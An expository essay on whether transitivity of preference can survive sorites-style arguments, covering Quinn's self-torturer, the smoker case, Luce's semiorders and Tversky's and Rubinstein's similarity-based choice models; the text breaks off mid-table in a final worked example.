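# Transitive preferences and the sorites: whether the axiom can be defended, and what coherence theorems lose without it

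## Preference, transitivity and the sorites paradox

Transitivity is the condition that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C. Economists and decision theorists count it among the axioms of rational choice, and most people at first find it too obvious to need a defence. Some philosophers, however, think that it is false or that a reasonable person may violate it. Their best-known arguments describe a person who faces a long series of small steps, each of which looks worth taking, though the series ends in an outcome plainly worse than the starting point. This resembles the sorites paradox, an ancient puzzle about vague words in which someone removes grains from a heap one at a time and no single removal seems to stop it being a heap. Much of the dispute is about how close the resemblance is.

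### The conditions on preference

An agent strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when it ranks A above B. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when it ranks the two as equally good. It weakly prefers A to B, written A ≽ B, when it ranks A at least as high as B. Logicians usually start from weak preference and use it to define the other two, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). A ≻ B then means that A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not, so an agent cannot strictly prefer A to B and also B to A.

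Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity requires that if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C. A stronger version replaces strict preference (≻) with weak preference (≽), which means preference or indifference, so that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The stronger version entails the first. Suppose A ≻ B and B ≻ C. The stronger version gives A ≽ C. If C ≽ A were also true, then C ≽ A and A ≽ B would together give C ≽ B, which contradicts B ≻ C. So A ≻ C. Acyclicity is weaker than both versions, since it forbids only a chain of strict preferences that returns to its starting point.

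Three options are enough to pull these conditions apart.

| Preferences over A, B and C | Complete? | Transitive? | Acyclic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ≻ B, with C unranked against both | no | yes | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, A ~ C | yes | no | yes |
| A ~ B, B ~ C, C ≻ A | yes | plain version only | yes |
| A ≻ B, B ≻ C, C ≻ A | yes | no | no |

Preferences that violate acyclicity also violate transitivity. If someone has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B, B ≻ C and C ≻ A, transitivity applied to the first two gives A ≻ C, which contradicts the third.

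The gap in the first row is different from indifference, though the two can look alike to an observer. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines someone who cannot compare an apple with an orange. If she were indifferent, a small blemish on the apple would make her prefer the orange. If she has a gap in her preferences, she may still have no preference after the apple gets slightly worse. Philosophers call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Many philosophers doubt that rationality requires completeness, and Richard Jeffrey proposed a milder demand, that it be possible to fill in the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement.

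An example of the second row is a car buyer who notices different features depending on which two cars she is comparing. She prefers A to B because it is faster and B to C because it is safer. When she compares A and C, she notices only their looks, which she likes equally.

A single example, also from Gustafsson, illustrates the last two rows. Cups of coffee A, B and C contain one, two and three lumps of sugar. A drinker with a sweet tooth cannot taste the difference between A and B or between B and C, but she can taste the difference between A and C. If she cares only about taste, her preferences are those of the third row. If she also prefers less sugar whenever the taste is the same, she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, as in the fourth row. A slight benefit at each step too small to taste is enough to turn a seemingly harmless failure of transitivity in her indifference into a cycle.

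Critics of transitivity often call a relation "intransitive", but logicians use that word for a much stronger property. In their sense, a relation is intransitive if, whenever A bears it to B and B bears it to C, A does not bear it to C. The University of Oxford's *Tutorial Eight*, a logic handout, gives the example "is the mother of". As Carlson points out in *Intransitivity without Zeno’s Paradox*, the critics claim only that the relation is nontransitive, meaning that transitivity fails for at least one triple of options.

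### Putting numbers on preferences

A utility function u gives each option a number, and it represents an agent's preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. On a finite set of options such a function exists just in case weak preference is complete and transitive, a result that appears as the first theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). One direction takes two lines:

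Preferences that u represents are complete, because of any two numbers, one is at least as great as the other. They are also transitive, because if u(A) ≥ u(B) and u(B) ≥ u(C), then u(A) ≥ u(C).

For the other direction, let each option's score be the number of options, itself included, that the agent ranks no higher than it. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option that counts towards B's score also counts towards A's, so A scores at least as high. If A ≽ B fails, completeness gives B ≻ A. Every option that counts towards A's score then counts towards B's, and B itself counts towards B's score but not A's, so B scores higher.

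The theorem explains why economists hold on to the axiom so firmly. To represent the cycle in the table, u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which is impossible. Veit (2024) observes in *What to make of intransitive preferences?* that many economic models could not derive utilities from preferences without transitivity. However, the theorem's utilities represent only the order of the options, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same ranking. Measuring how much an agent prefers one option to another requires preferences over lotteries and some further axioms.

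### Preferring, having reason to prefer, and being better

Transitivity can be a claim about what some agent prefers, about what it is rational to prefer, or about what is better. The literature shifts between these claims, and an argument that refutes one may not refute the others.

An agent's preferences are facts about that agent. Most philosophers take a preference to be a comparative judgement that explains the agent's choices. On the rival "revealed preference" view, which has been popular among economists, a preference is just a pattern of choice, and completeness follows automatically because someone who has to choose will choose something. On either view, people can certainly have cyclic preferences. George Schumm's example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, has three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The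 agent finds the boxes equal colour by colour, with three exceptions: she prefers the red ball in box 1 to the one in box 2, the green ball in box 2 to the one in box 3, and the blue ball in box 3 to the one in box 1. So she prefers box 1 to box 2, box 2 to box 3, and box 3 to box 1. As in the coffee example, her indifference is not transitive, because she prefers the first red ball to the second but finds both equal to the third.

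Transitivity can remain a standard even if such people exist, just as mistakes in addition do not refute arithmetic. The second claim concerns that standard. The usual view is that rationality requires transitive preferences, but Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that it does so only in some cases. Veit goes further and rejects the search for one true theory of rationality, arguing that the axiom is useful in some models and misleading in others.

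Betterness is a relation between outcomes, regardless of who wants them. The case for its transitivity rests partly on grammar. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023) discuss a schema for every gradable adjective: if x is more F than y and y is more F than z, then x is more F than z. Saying that the soup is better than the salad and the salad better than the dessert, but that the soup is not better than the dessert, seems to them about as bad as an outright contradiction. John Broome likewise holds that transitivity belongs to the meaning of "better". Donald Davidson made a similar point about preference by comparing it with length. If "longer than" were not transitive, he argued, it would be hard to say what measuring length with numbers meant. Paul Anand answered with a comparison to sport, where the top team can lose to a lower one that happens to have the right line-up against it, and no one finds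 this paradoxical. His answer has some force against Davidson, since a preference might be more like the result of a match than like a length. It has less force against the claim about betterness, because "beats" is not the comparative of any adjective.

How much the distinction matters depends on how the three relations are connected. If a rational preference is a judgement about which option is better, then whatever makes betterness transitive makes rational preference transitive too. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, describes the picture most people start from: a rational agent tries to judge accurately which outcomes are better, then acts to bring about one that is no worse than any other available. This picture allows some outcomes to go unranked but rules out cycles. Critics reject different parts of it. As Asgeirsson reads them in *The Influence of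 the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, Warren Quinn denied that "rationally preferable to" is transitive but accepted that "better than" is, while Larry Temkin questioned whether even "better than" is transitive. A reply to Temkin that appeals to the meaning of "better" therefore does not answer Quinn.

### The sorites paradox

The sorites paradox is usually credited to Eubulides, a Greek philosopher of the fourth century BC. Its name comes from *soros*, the Greek word for "heap". One version begins with a million grains of wheat.

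1. A million grains make a heap.
2. For any number n greater than 1, if n grains make a heap, then n − 1 grains make a heap.
3. Therefore one grain makes a heap.

The absurd conclusion follows after 999,999 applications of the second premise. That premise is an instance of the tolerance principle, the claim that one very small step never changes whether a vague word applies. The same reasoning works for height. A man of 2,000 millimetres is tall, and losing one millimetre surely cannot stop a tall man from being tall, so after six hundred such steps it follows that a man of 1,400 millimetres is tall.

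A sorites argument needs a finite series, ordered along the dimension that determines whether the word applies. Neighbours in the series must differ only slightly or not noticeably, and the word must be true of the first member and false of the last. Borderline cases lie between the ends. The word neither clearly applies to them nor clearly fails to apply, as may be true of "tall" for a man of 1,780 millimetres. Borderline cases help to explain why no one can identify the millimetre at which a man stops being tall.

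Most theorists of vagueness reject the tolerance principle. If it is false, ordinary logic implies that for some n, n grains make a heap and n − 1 do not. That sounds nearly as odd as the paradox, and theories of vagueness differ over how to respond to it. But accepting the principle means accepting that a single grain makes a heap. The principle therefore looks true at every step but cannot be true of them all, which gives anyone who relies on a long series of plausible steps some reason for caution.

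The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) also contains two everyday versions from Dorothy Edgington that concern action instead of words. In one, an unwelcome task has to get done, but it never matters whether one does it today or tomorrow. In the other, a dieter does not care about the difference one chocolate will make to her weight.

### The general form of the attack

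The dieter's chocolates are an instance of a general argument against transitivity, which the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve and the economist Ken Binmore state in *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*. They describe an act that an agent can repeat, with a significant benefit and a negligible drawback each time. However often she has already done it, doing it once more seems reasonable. Yet after enough repetitions the combined drawbacks outweigh the combined benefits, and she would rather never have started.

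S₀ is the situation in which she has not begun, and Sₙ is the situation after n acts. She prefers S₁ to S₀, S₂ to S₁, and so on up to Sₙ. Repeated application of transitivity implies that she should prefer Sₙ to S₀, but she prefers S₀ to Sₙ. So either she is wrong about at least one step, or she is wrong about the two ends, or transitivity is false. The critic proposes rejecting transitivity, the principle that links the steps. Hardly anyone blames the logic that links the steps in the sorites, where the suspect premise is the one about the small steps themselves.

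Arithmetic seems to favour the defender. If a utility function represents the agent's preferences, the change in utility from S₀ to Sₙ is the sum of the changes at each step, so it can be negative only if at least one step lowers utility. Suppose that each of six successive acts brings a benefit of 3, and that the acts do harm of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. The total benefit is 18 and the total harm is 21, so the whole series leaves the agent worse off, but the fourth, fifth and sixth acts each leave her worse off too. She should have stopped after the second or the third.

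This argument will not persuade a critic. A utility function exists only if the preferences are transitive, so the arithmetic assumes what the critic disputes. It implies that some step must have been a mistake, but it doesn't identify which one or explain why that step looked like a good idea to the agent when she took it.

Voorhoeve and Binmore accept that a defender owes her more than that. The defender has to insist that she revise at least one of her pairwise preferences, and should ideally be able to help her do so by locating the mistake. She may have accepted a description that no situation could fit, or she may be weighing the options against each other in the wrong way. If the weighing is at fault, the defender should also explain why it is so tempting and offer a better procedure. Voorhoeve and Binmore find a contradiction in the description if the bad effect of a single act is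 never perceptible, and a fault in the weighing if the effect is sometimes perceptible but always slight.

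## The self-torturer and steps too small to feel

Warren Quinn published the best-known series of this kind in 1990. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1994), a reprint of that essay, he describes a man who agrees to wear a portable medical device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and each setting adds so little current that he cannot feel the increase. At the start of every week he may try out and compare any settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. Otherwise, he may only leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting, at most once a week, and he may never turn it back. Each advance earns him $10,000.

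If he advances every week, he will reach the top after about nineteen years with $10 million. But settings far enough apart do feel different, and he can foresee that he will eventually be in so much pain that he would gladly give up his fortune to return to 0. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) points out that even fairly moderate pain could ruin the rest of his life, because it would be constant and permanent.

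### Ordinary preferences that form a cycle

The argument from this case to cyclic preferences needs three premises:

1. The man prefers more money to less and less pain to more, and nothing else about the settings matters to him.
2. Neighbouring settings always feel the same to him.
3. He prefers setting 0 with no money to setting 1,000 with $10 million.

The first two premises imply that he prefers setting 1 to setting 0, setting 2 to setting 1, and so on up to setting 1,000, because neighbours differ only in money. By transitivity, he should then prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0. But he prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000, so his preferences form a cycle through all 1,001 settings.

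The self-torturer need not have strange tastes. Most people would like more money, and most would refuse to spend their lives in agony for any sum. Quinn also ruled out some easy explanations of how the man could go wrong. In *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, Portmore sets out the assumptions that the man is rational, knows all the relevant facts and has the willpower to stop wherever he chooses. Portmore finds the same structure in moral preferences. An authority deciding how many citizens must cut their carbon emissions may always prefer to require cuts from one citizen fewer, yet prefer requiring them from everyone to requiring them from no one.

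The stepwise preferences do not seem to come from a failure to look ahead, either. In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Tenenbaum and Raffman ask what the man should do if he faced a single, isolated choice between two neighbouring settings. It seems rational for him to take the money, wherever on the dial the settings lie. They also imagine a self-torturer with amnesia, who at every stage blames his pain on an accidental injury and has no reason to expect another offer. He also ends up in agony, but he does not seem irrational. White agrees about the single choice and thinks that anyone who disagrees is denying that there is a puzzle.

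Quinn believed that the standard theory of rational choice implies that the man should advance every week, since he prefers each setting to the one below it. Voorhoeve and Binmore reply that the theory counts cyclic preferences as irrational, so a theorist who holds it would advise him to reconsider his preferences. Tenenbaum and Raffman agree that the case reveals no inconsistency in the theory, but they think the difficulty is that the man's preferences do not look irrational. Quinn thought that telling the man to get better preferences invited bad faith. He asked what the man should do with the preferences he has, and recommended that he choose a reasonable plan and keep to it.

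### Indifference that is not transitive

The second premise concerns the limits of the man's senses, and economists already had a formal theory of such limits. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, noted that ordinary utility theory requires people to tell apart any two levels of utility, however close. He gave axioms for preferences that drop this requirement and allow indifference to be intransitive.

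His example, quoted in Suzuki's *Prolegomena to Threshold Utility Maximiser's Preference Logic* (2010), resembles Gustafsson's example of three cups of coffee but uses 401 cups. The first contains one cube of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five cubes. The drinker prefers the first cup to the last but is indifferent between each cup and the next.

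Luce called preferences of this kind a semiorder. In a semiorder, an agent prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. In symbols, there is a function u and a positive number δ such that

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + δ.

If the values of two options lie within δ of each other, the agent is indifferent between them.

Strict preference remains transitive in a semiorder. If x ≻ y and y ≻ z, then u(x) exceeds u(y) by more than δ and u(y) exceeds u(z) by more than δ. So u(x) exceeds u(z) by more than 2δ, which implies x ≻ z. A semiorder therefore cannot contain a cycle of strict preferences, however many options there are.

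The same idea has a version without numbers. Dana Scott and Patrick Suppes proved in 1958 that preferences over a finite set of options have a threshold representation exactly when they meet three conditions:

- No option is preferred to itself.
- If w ≻ x and y ≻ z, then w ≻ z or y ≻ x.
- If w ≻ x and x ≻ y, then for any option z, w ≻ z or z ≻ y.

By the second condition, if two pairs each contain one option that is noticeably better than the other, and the pairs swap their worse options, at least one of the better options is still noticeably better than its new partner. By the third condition, if A is noticeably better than B, and B is noticeably better than C, no option is indistinguishable from both A and C. In *Vagueness, Tolerance and Non-Transitive Entailment*, van Rooij (2011) applies the conditions to comparisons other than preference, such as "noticeably taller than". With a margin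 of two centimetres, a man of 180 centimetres is not noticeably taller than one of 178.5, who is not noticeably taller than one of 177, but the first is noticeably taller than the last.

The self-torturer's feelings about pain alone could form a semiorder. Suppose that he notices a difference in pain only between settings more than 50 apart, and forget the money. He is indifferent between 0 and 50 and between 50 and 100, but he prefers 0 to 100. There is no cycle here. It appears only when money decides every comparison in which he cannot tell the pains apart:

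| Choice | Can he feel a difference? | What decides | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 50 | no | $500,000 more at 50 | 50 ≻ 0 |
| 50 or 100 | no | $500,000 more at 100 | 100 ≻ 50 |
| 0 or 100 | yes | less pain at 0 | 0 ≻ 100 |

A real person would probably put up with a barely noticeable pain for a million dollars, so his cycle would be longer than this one. But it would arise for the same reason, because he would choose between neighbouring options by the money and between the two ends by the pain.

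It matters that the threshold applies to pain and not to money. If the man instead gave each setting a single value for its pain and money together, and preferred one setting to another only when its value was higher by more than δ, his preferences would be a semiorder and could not form a cycle. He might fail to notice that one setting was slightly better overall than the next, but a series of strict preferences could not lead him to a setting he liked less than setting 0. Luce's theory therefore supports the critic of transitivity less than it may seem to. It gives grounds for accepting non-transitive indifference, but a critic who wants cyclic strict preferences must also defend ignoring differences in pain that are too small to feel.

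### Whether every step can feel the same

Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997), in *Self torture and group beneficence*, think Quinn's argument goes wrong at the second premise. In their proposal, as Tenenbaum and Raffman report it, the man tries the settings in different orders during a trial period and describes what he feels each time in words such as "not painful", "slightly painful" or "moderately painful". Afterwards he gets a record of how often he used each description at each setting. Since the records for the lowest and highest settings clearly differ, the records for at least two neighbouring settings must differ too.

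The difference may be small. The man might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent of the time, while for the next setting the figures are 96 and 4 per cent. Arntzenius and McCarthy argue that he would be unreasonable not to treat this as evidence that the higher setting is more painful. He should expect slightly more pain there, and at some point on the dial the extra money will stop making up for it.

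Voorhoeve and Binmore go further and argue that Quinn's description contradicts itself. They call the self-torturer Alice. She may feel differently at the same setting on different occasions, perhaps because of random processes in her nervous system, so they describe how a setting feels by the proportion of time she spends at each level of discomfort. Two settings feel the same if those proportions are identical. This relation is transitive, because if the proportions at 0 are identical to those at 1, and those at 1 to those at 2, then those at 0 are identical to those at 2. So if every pair of neighbouring settings felt the same, Alice would feel no more discomfort at 1,000 than at 0, yet Quinn says that she is in terrible pain at 1,000.

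Quinn cannot avoid the argument by making the increments of current smaller. That would lengthen the series, but the argument works for a series of any length.

Their illustration compares settings 10 and 11. At setting 10 Alice has $100,000, and at any given time she has a 0.82 probability of feeling no discomfort and a 0.18 probability of feeling slight discomfort. At setting 11 she has $110,000, and the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.19. She must therefore decide whether $10,000 is worth an extra one per cent chance of slight discomfort at any given moment for the rest of her life. At setting 10 she may well decide that it is. But if each of the thousand steps moved one per cent of her time up to the next level of discomfort, together they would raise her average discomfort by ten levels.

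### Limited senses without a smallest noticeable difference

This reply does not require Alice to have superhuman senses. Voorhoeve and Binmore use a meter that displays only whole kilovolts to answer the objection that some increases in current are too small for anyone ever to detect. If someone raises the voltage from zero in tiny increments, at some point the display will change from 0 kV to 1 kV. Even on this crude meter, an increment of any size will sometimes change the reading. Alice's nervous system could be equally crude and still respond differently to some pair of neighbouring settings.

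They therefore reject the idea of a least noticeable difference for a person who goes up the whole dial, and they think Luce seems to suggest otherwise. But they accept that two neighbouring settings could be indistinguishable to Alice in more limited ways.

The self-torturer might be unable to tell two adjacent settings apart by switching back and forth between them, even if her reports differ when she reaches each one from 0. This could happen because what she feels at a setting may depend on the current she felt just before. Suppose that when she goes straight from 0 to 750, she reports great pain 51 per cent of the time and very great pain 49 per cent of the time, and that when she goes straight from 0 to 751, the figures are reversed. But when she switches between 750 and 751, she reports each level of pain exactly half the time at both settings.

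She might also be unable to tell two similar currents apart because her memory of the first always shifts to match the second. She would then think she had felt the same all along, but she could be wrong.

Neither possibility makes the second premise true. As Alice goes up the dial, she experiences 750 after 749 and then 751 after 750. Even if she cannot tell 750 and 751 apart by switching between them, how she feels may change when she goes from 750 to 751 in that sequence. And if her memory hides a change in pain, the pain has still changed. Both possibilities help explain why the premise is so convincing, since people who imagine the case tend to think about one isolated comparison or about trying to remember the previous setting.

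In a blog post also titled *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Chappell (2011) makes a related distinction between experiences that a person cannot tell apart and experiences that really feel the same. A person may be able to tell adjacent settings apart indirectly. If setting 3 is noticeably more painful than setting 1 but not noticeably more painful than setting 2, then 2 must be more painful than 1, though the man could not have discovered this by comparing 1 and 2 directly. Joe Rachiele objected in the comments that Quinn rules this out. Rachiele reads Quinn as stipulating that no third setting would help the man distinguish two adjacent ones, and adds that if one did, Quinn could make the increments smaller.

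But this stronger assumption is inconsistent too. The man can tell 0 from 1,000. If no third setting separates two neighbours, whatever he can tell from 0 he can also tell from 1, so he can tell 1 from 1,000. By the same reasoning he can tell 2 from 1,000, then 3, and eventually 1,000 from itself, which is impossible. Making the increments smaller adds steps to the derivation but doesn't remove the contradiction.

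### What the man cares about

One of several objections Tenenbaum and Raffman raise to Arntzenius and McCarthy is that the man may care only about how he feels right now. A record of how often he would use certain words at other times and in other circumstances does not show that he feels any difference at the moment he turns the dial.

This is a fair objection to treating the record as a measure of everything the man minds about pain, but it does little to restore the second premise. He is choosing a current that he will live with for decades, and he prefers 0 to 1,000 because of how he would feel during those decades. If the same reason is to count when he compares adjacent settings, he has to consider how he will feel later as well as in the seconds after he turns the dial. His preferences would certainly form a cycle if he considered the coming years when comparing 0 with 1,000 and only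 the present moment when comparing adjacent settings. But a cycle produced by switching standards between comparisons is not an obvious example of rational preference.

### The smoker

Their other main objection is more troublesome. Arntzenius and McCarthy's solution assumes that the man is uncertain about the point at which more pain stops being worth more money, and that the record could reveal it. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe a similar case in which there is no such point.

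Many smokers think that the pleasures of smoking, however often repeated, do not make up for disease and an early death. Yet they always prefer to smoke the next cigarette, because one more can hardly make a difference. Suppose that each cigarette does a little damage to the lungs and the damage accumulates. Arntzenius and McCarthy's advice could then apply, since a smoker who took proper account of the damage might find a point at which she should stop. Suppose instead that each cigarette carries the same small, independent risk of a mutation that causes cancer. Every cigarette then offers the same pleasure for the same risk, so there is no hidden tipping point.

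The small risks still add up. Suppose each cigarette carried a one in 100,000 risk of causing cancer. A woman who smoked twenty a day for forty years would smoke about 292,000 cigarettes, and her chance of escaping cancer would be 0.99999 to the power of 292,000, or about 5 per cent.

On the standard theory, if the smoker maximises expected utility and each cigarette is worth its own risk, then all of them together are worth their combined risk, because the risk from 292,000 cigarettes cannot be more than 292,000 times the risk from one. So if she thinks a lifetime of smoking is not worth it, she must be giving too little weight to the risk of a single cigarette. On this account, she makes the same small mistake with every cigarette, so there is no particular one at which she went wrong.

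Tenenbaum and Raffman object that if the smoker's preferences are stable and the pleasure never changes, the theory appears to allow her only to smoke every cigarette or none. They find it obvious that a person could rationally smoke a few and then quit. They see the same problem when a parent skips the car seat on one short trip, or a driver goes slightly over the speed limit to avoid being late for a meeting. According to the theory, such a person can coherently do this once only if she would do it in every similar situation, despite the danger of doing it every time.

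How much this counts against the theory depends on how literally one takes the assumption that every choice is identical. Real choices differ, since the first cigarette after dinner may be worth more than the twentieth of the day, and being late matters more for some meetings than for others. If the benefits vary, an expected utility maximiser can accept the risk on some occasions and refuse it on others. The all-or-nothing verdict applies only when all the benefits and risks are the same, and few people have firm intuitions about such cases. Even so, Tenenbaum and Raffman have shown that the puzzle does not depend on undetectable differences or on ignorance of a tipping point. The smoker can know the exact risk of each cigarette and still want to smoke it.

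### Steps with a slight cost

The argument about identical feelings defeats the version of Quinn's case in which no step makes Alice feel any worse, but it does not show that every step makes her feel noticeably worse. The dial probably has far more settings than there are levels of discomfort she can experience, so she may often feel exactly the same at neighbouring settings. But the pain has to increase somewhere. If it increases at only a few steps, those steps must make a large difference, and she would have good reason to refuse them. If the increase is spread over many steps, each may make only a slight difference, and $10,000 may still seem generous payment for it.

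A critic can therefore give up the second premise and say, as Erik Carlson does in his revision of the case, that each step adds at most a very slight pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman also think the puzzle survives this change. Accepting a slight pain for a large sum seems as reasonable as accepting an imperceptible pain, and preferring poverty to lasting agony seems as reasonable as before. The smoker's case belongs with this version, since each cigarette does a small but real harm.

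Arntzenius and McCarthy anticipated this move and replied that extra money is worth less to someone who already has a lot of it, so at some point even a slight pain will matter more than the next payment. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that this point might come too late, after the man would already give back everything to return to 0, and that larger payments at the higher settings could delay it further. So the declining value of money does not show, independently of transitivity, that he must meet a bad bargain before it is too late.

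The critic's remaining support comes from one-off choices between adjacent settings. Tenenbaum and Raffman imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as the pain at some high setting on the dial. Scientists offer him $100,000 to take a single injection, never to be repeated, of a vitamin drug that will make his back worse by an amount too small for him to detect. It seems that he may accept, and perhaps that he should. But any theory that requires transitive preferences and treats each choice independently implies that there is some level of pain at which a person like Barry should not take the money, even though he faces no series of offers.

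This consequence is less strange than it sounds because, as Chappell points out, an increase in pain too small to notice may still be large once its duration is taken into account. If the self-torturer has forty years to live, Quinn's $10,000 comes to about 68 cents a day, and someone already in severe pain might reasonably refuse to make it worse for that amount. Barry's $100,000 comes to nearly seven dollars a day, which is harder to turn down but still looks like a much worse deal than the lump sum does. Dividing the money by days makes it easier to believe that refusing could be right at some setting, but it doesn't identify the setting or explain why accepting seemed clearly right at every one.

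## Decision rules that ignore small differences

In Erik Carlson's 1996 version of the self-torturer case, Alice accepts a very slight increase in pain for each $10,000. This description is logically consistent, so a defender of transitivity has to find the mistake in how she compares the settings.

According to Voorhoeve and Binmore, Alice uses a similarity-based rule. She ignores a dimension on which two options are similar and chooses by the dimension on which they differ. Psychologists and economists have studied such rules since the 1960s. They are easy to follow and can produce cycles. This explains how Alice could come to have cyclic preferences, but not whether she ought to change them.

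### Rubinstein's three stages

The economist Ariel Rubinstein (1988), in *Similarity and decision-making under risk*, proposed a procedure of this kind for choices between lotteries. He restated it for payments at different dates in *“Economics and Psychology”?* (2003). An agent who has to choose between two options that differ on two dimensions goes through up to three stages:

1. She looks for dominance. If one option is better on both dimensions, she chooses it.
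2. She looks for similarity. If the options are similar on one dimension only, she ignores that dimension and chooses the option that is better on the other.
3. If neither stage has decided the matter, she uses some other criterion, which the procedure leaves open.

One of Rubinstein's examples is a choice between a 25 per cent chance of $3,000 and a 20 per cent chance of $4,000. He believes that many people find the probabilities similar and the amounts different, so they choose the $4,000 lottery. If the choice is between $3,000 for certain and an 80 per cent chance of $4,000, almost everyone sees a real difference on both dimensions, and a dislike of risk may lead them to take the certain $3,000. An expected utility maximiser could not strictly prefer the $4,000 lottery in the first pair and the certain $3,000 in the second. The probabilities in the first pair are a quarter of those in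 the second, so whichever prize has the higher expected utility in one pair also has it in the other. This pattern of choices is a form of the Allais paradox, a conflict between expected utility theory and the choices people make.

Alice's reasoning fits the procedure. Neither of two neighbouring settings dominates the other, because the higher one brings more money and more pain. At the second stage she treats an 18 per cent chance of slight discomfort as similar to a 19 per cent chance, but she sees a clear difference between $100,000 and $110,000, so she turns the dial. When she compares setting 0 with setting 1,000, neither the pain nor the money is similar, so she goes on to the third stage and decides on the basis of the pain that she ignored at every step.

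The result depends on what Alice counts as similar. In *Choice Procedure Consistent with Similarity Relations*, Aizpurua, Nieto and Uriarte give two possible standards. Two numbers might be similar if they differ by no more than a fixed amount, or if the larger is no more than a fixed multiple of the smaller. With a fixed multiple, $9,900,000 and $9,910,000 may also look similar, and then the second stage no longer leads her to take the money. Voorhoeve and Binmore suggest paying her more at the higher settings, which works, but the payments have to grow quickly. If she notices only increases of more than 1 per cent, $10,000 stops counting once she has $1 million, at setting 100. After that, each payment would have to exceed 1 per cent of her fortune to keep her turning the dial, and by setting 1,000 she would have more than $7.7 billion.

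### A cycle among three job applicants

Voorhoeve and Binmore illustrate the cycle with an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). An employer compares applicants x, y and z, whose scores for intelligence and experience are (2ε, 6ε), (3ε, 4ε) and (4ε, 2ε), where ε is a small amount. The employer counts two scores as similar if they differ by no more than ε, and at the third stage chooses the more intelligent applicant.

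| Choice | Gap in intelligence | Gap in experience | What decides | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x or y | ε, similar | 2ε, not similar | experience | x ≻ y |
| y or z | ε, similar | 2ε, not similar | experience | y ≻ z |
| x or z | 2ε, not similar | 4ε, not similar | intelligence, at the third stage | z ≻ x |

Tversky got the same cycle from a simpler rule. The employer chooses the more intelligent applicant if the gap in intelligence is greater than ε, and otherwise the more experienced one. Tversky called this a lexicographic semiorder. It works like dictionary order, in which the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same, except that a small enough difference on the first dimension counts as a tie. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, extend the idea to a longer list of criteria, each with its own threshold. The chooser picks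 the option that is better on the first criterion where the difference exceeds the threshold.

The self-torturer who could feel a difference only between settings more than 50 apart was following a lexicographic semiorder, with pain first and money second. Unlike Luce's semiorders, lexicographic semiorders allow cycles of strict preference, because a second dimension breaks ties on the first.

Tversky tested the rule in experiments, and the choices of some of his subjects did form cycles. (The reference list in Voorhoeve and Binmore's published article misdates his paper to 1967 and Rubinstein's to 1990.)

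### Adding up the differences

Tversky also described a more general model in which an agent can take every difference into account and still have cyclic preferences, so cycles don't require a rule that throws information away.

In this additive difference model, the agent compares two options one dimension at a time. Let uᵢ(x) be the value of option x on dimension i. She finds the difference uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y), uses a function φᵢ to determine how much a difference of that size matters, and adds up the results. With n dimensions,

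x ≽ y exactly when φ₁(u₁(x) − u₁(y)) + … + φₙ(uₙ(x) − uₙ(y)) ≥ 0.

Each φᵢ is continuous and increasing, and φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so an advantage for x counts as an equal disadvantage for y. If every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant, the rule is equivalent to giving each option a total score and comparing the totals. A lexicographic semiorder is an extreme case where one function stays at zero for small differences and then jumps.

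Tversky proved that whether such preferences are transitive depends on the number of dimensions:

- With one dimension, they are always transitive.
- With two, they are transitive if and only if φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t, so that the two functions are the same apart from a change of units.
- With three or more, they are transitive if and only if every φᵢ multiplies the difference by a constant.

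The condition for two dimensions follows from repeating an exchange. Suppose that a gain of a on one dimension exactly makes up for a loss of b on the other, so φ₁(a) = φ₂(b). An agent who makes this exchange twice is indifferent each time. If her indifference is transitive, she must be indifferent between the first option and the last, so φ₁(2a) = φ₂(2b). The same holds for any number of exchanges. The rate at which one dimension makes up for the other therefore cannot depend on the size of the differences.

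With three dimensions, using the same function for each does not guarantee transitivity. Suppose every difference counts as its square. A gain of 5 on one dimension exactly makes up for losses of 3 and 4 on the others, because 25 = 9 + 16. The agent makes this exchange and then another with the two losses swapped. She is indifferent each time, but overall she has gained 10 on one dimension and lost 7 on each of the others. Since 100 is greater than 49 + 49, she prefers the final option to the one she started with. If each gain were 4.99 instead of 5, she would reject either exchange alone but accept the two together, so her preferences would be cyclic.

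### Four settings on the dial

Suppose that in a smaller version of Alice's case, each turn of the dial adds 1 unit of pain and 2.5 units of money. A difference of m units of money has a weight of m, but a difference of d units of pain has a weight of d².

| Number of turns | Money gained | Weight of the added pain | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 1 | yes |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | yes |
| 3 | 7.5 | 9 | no |

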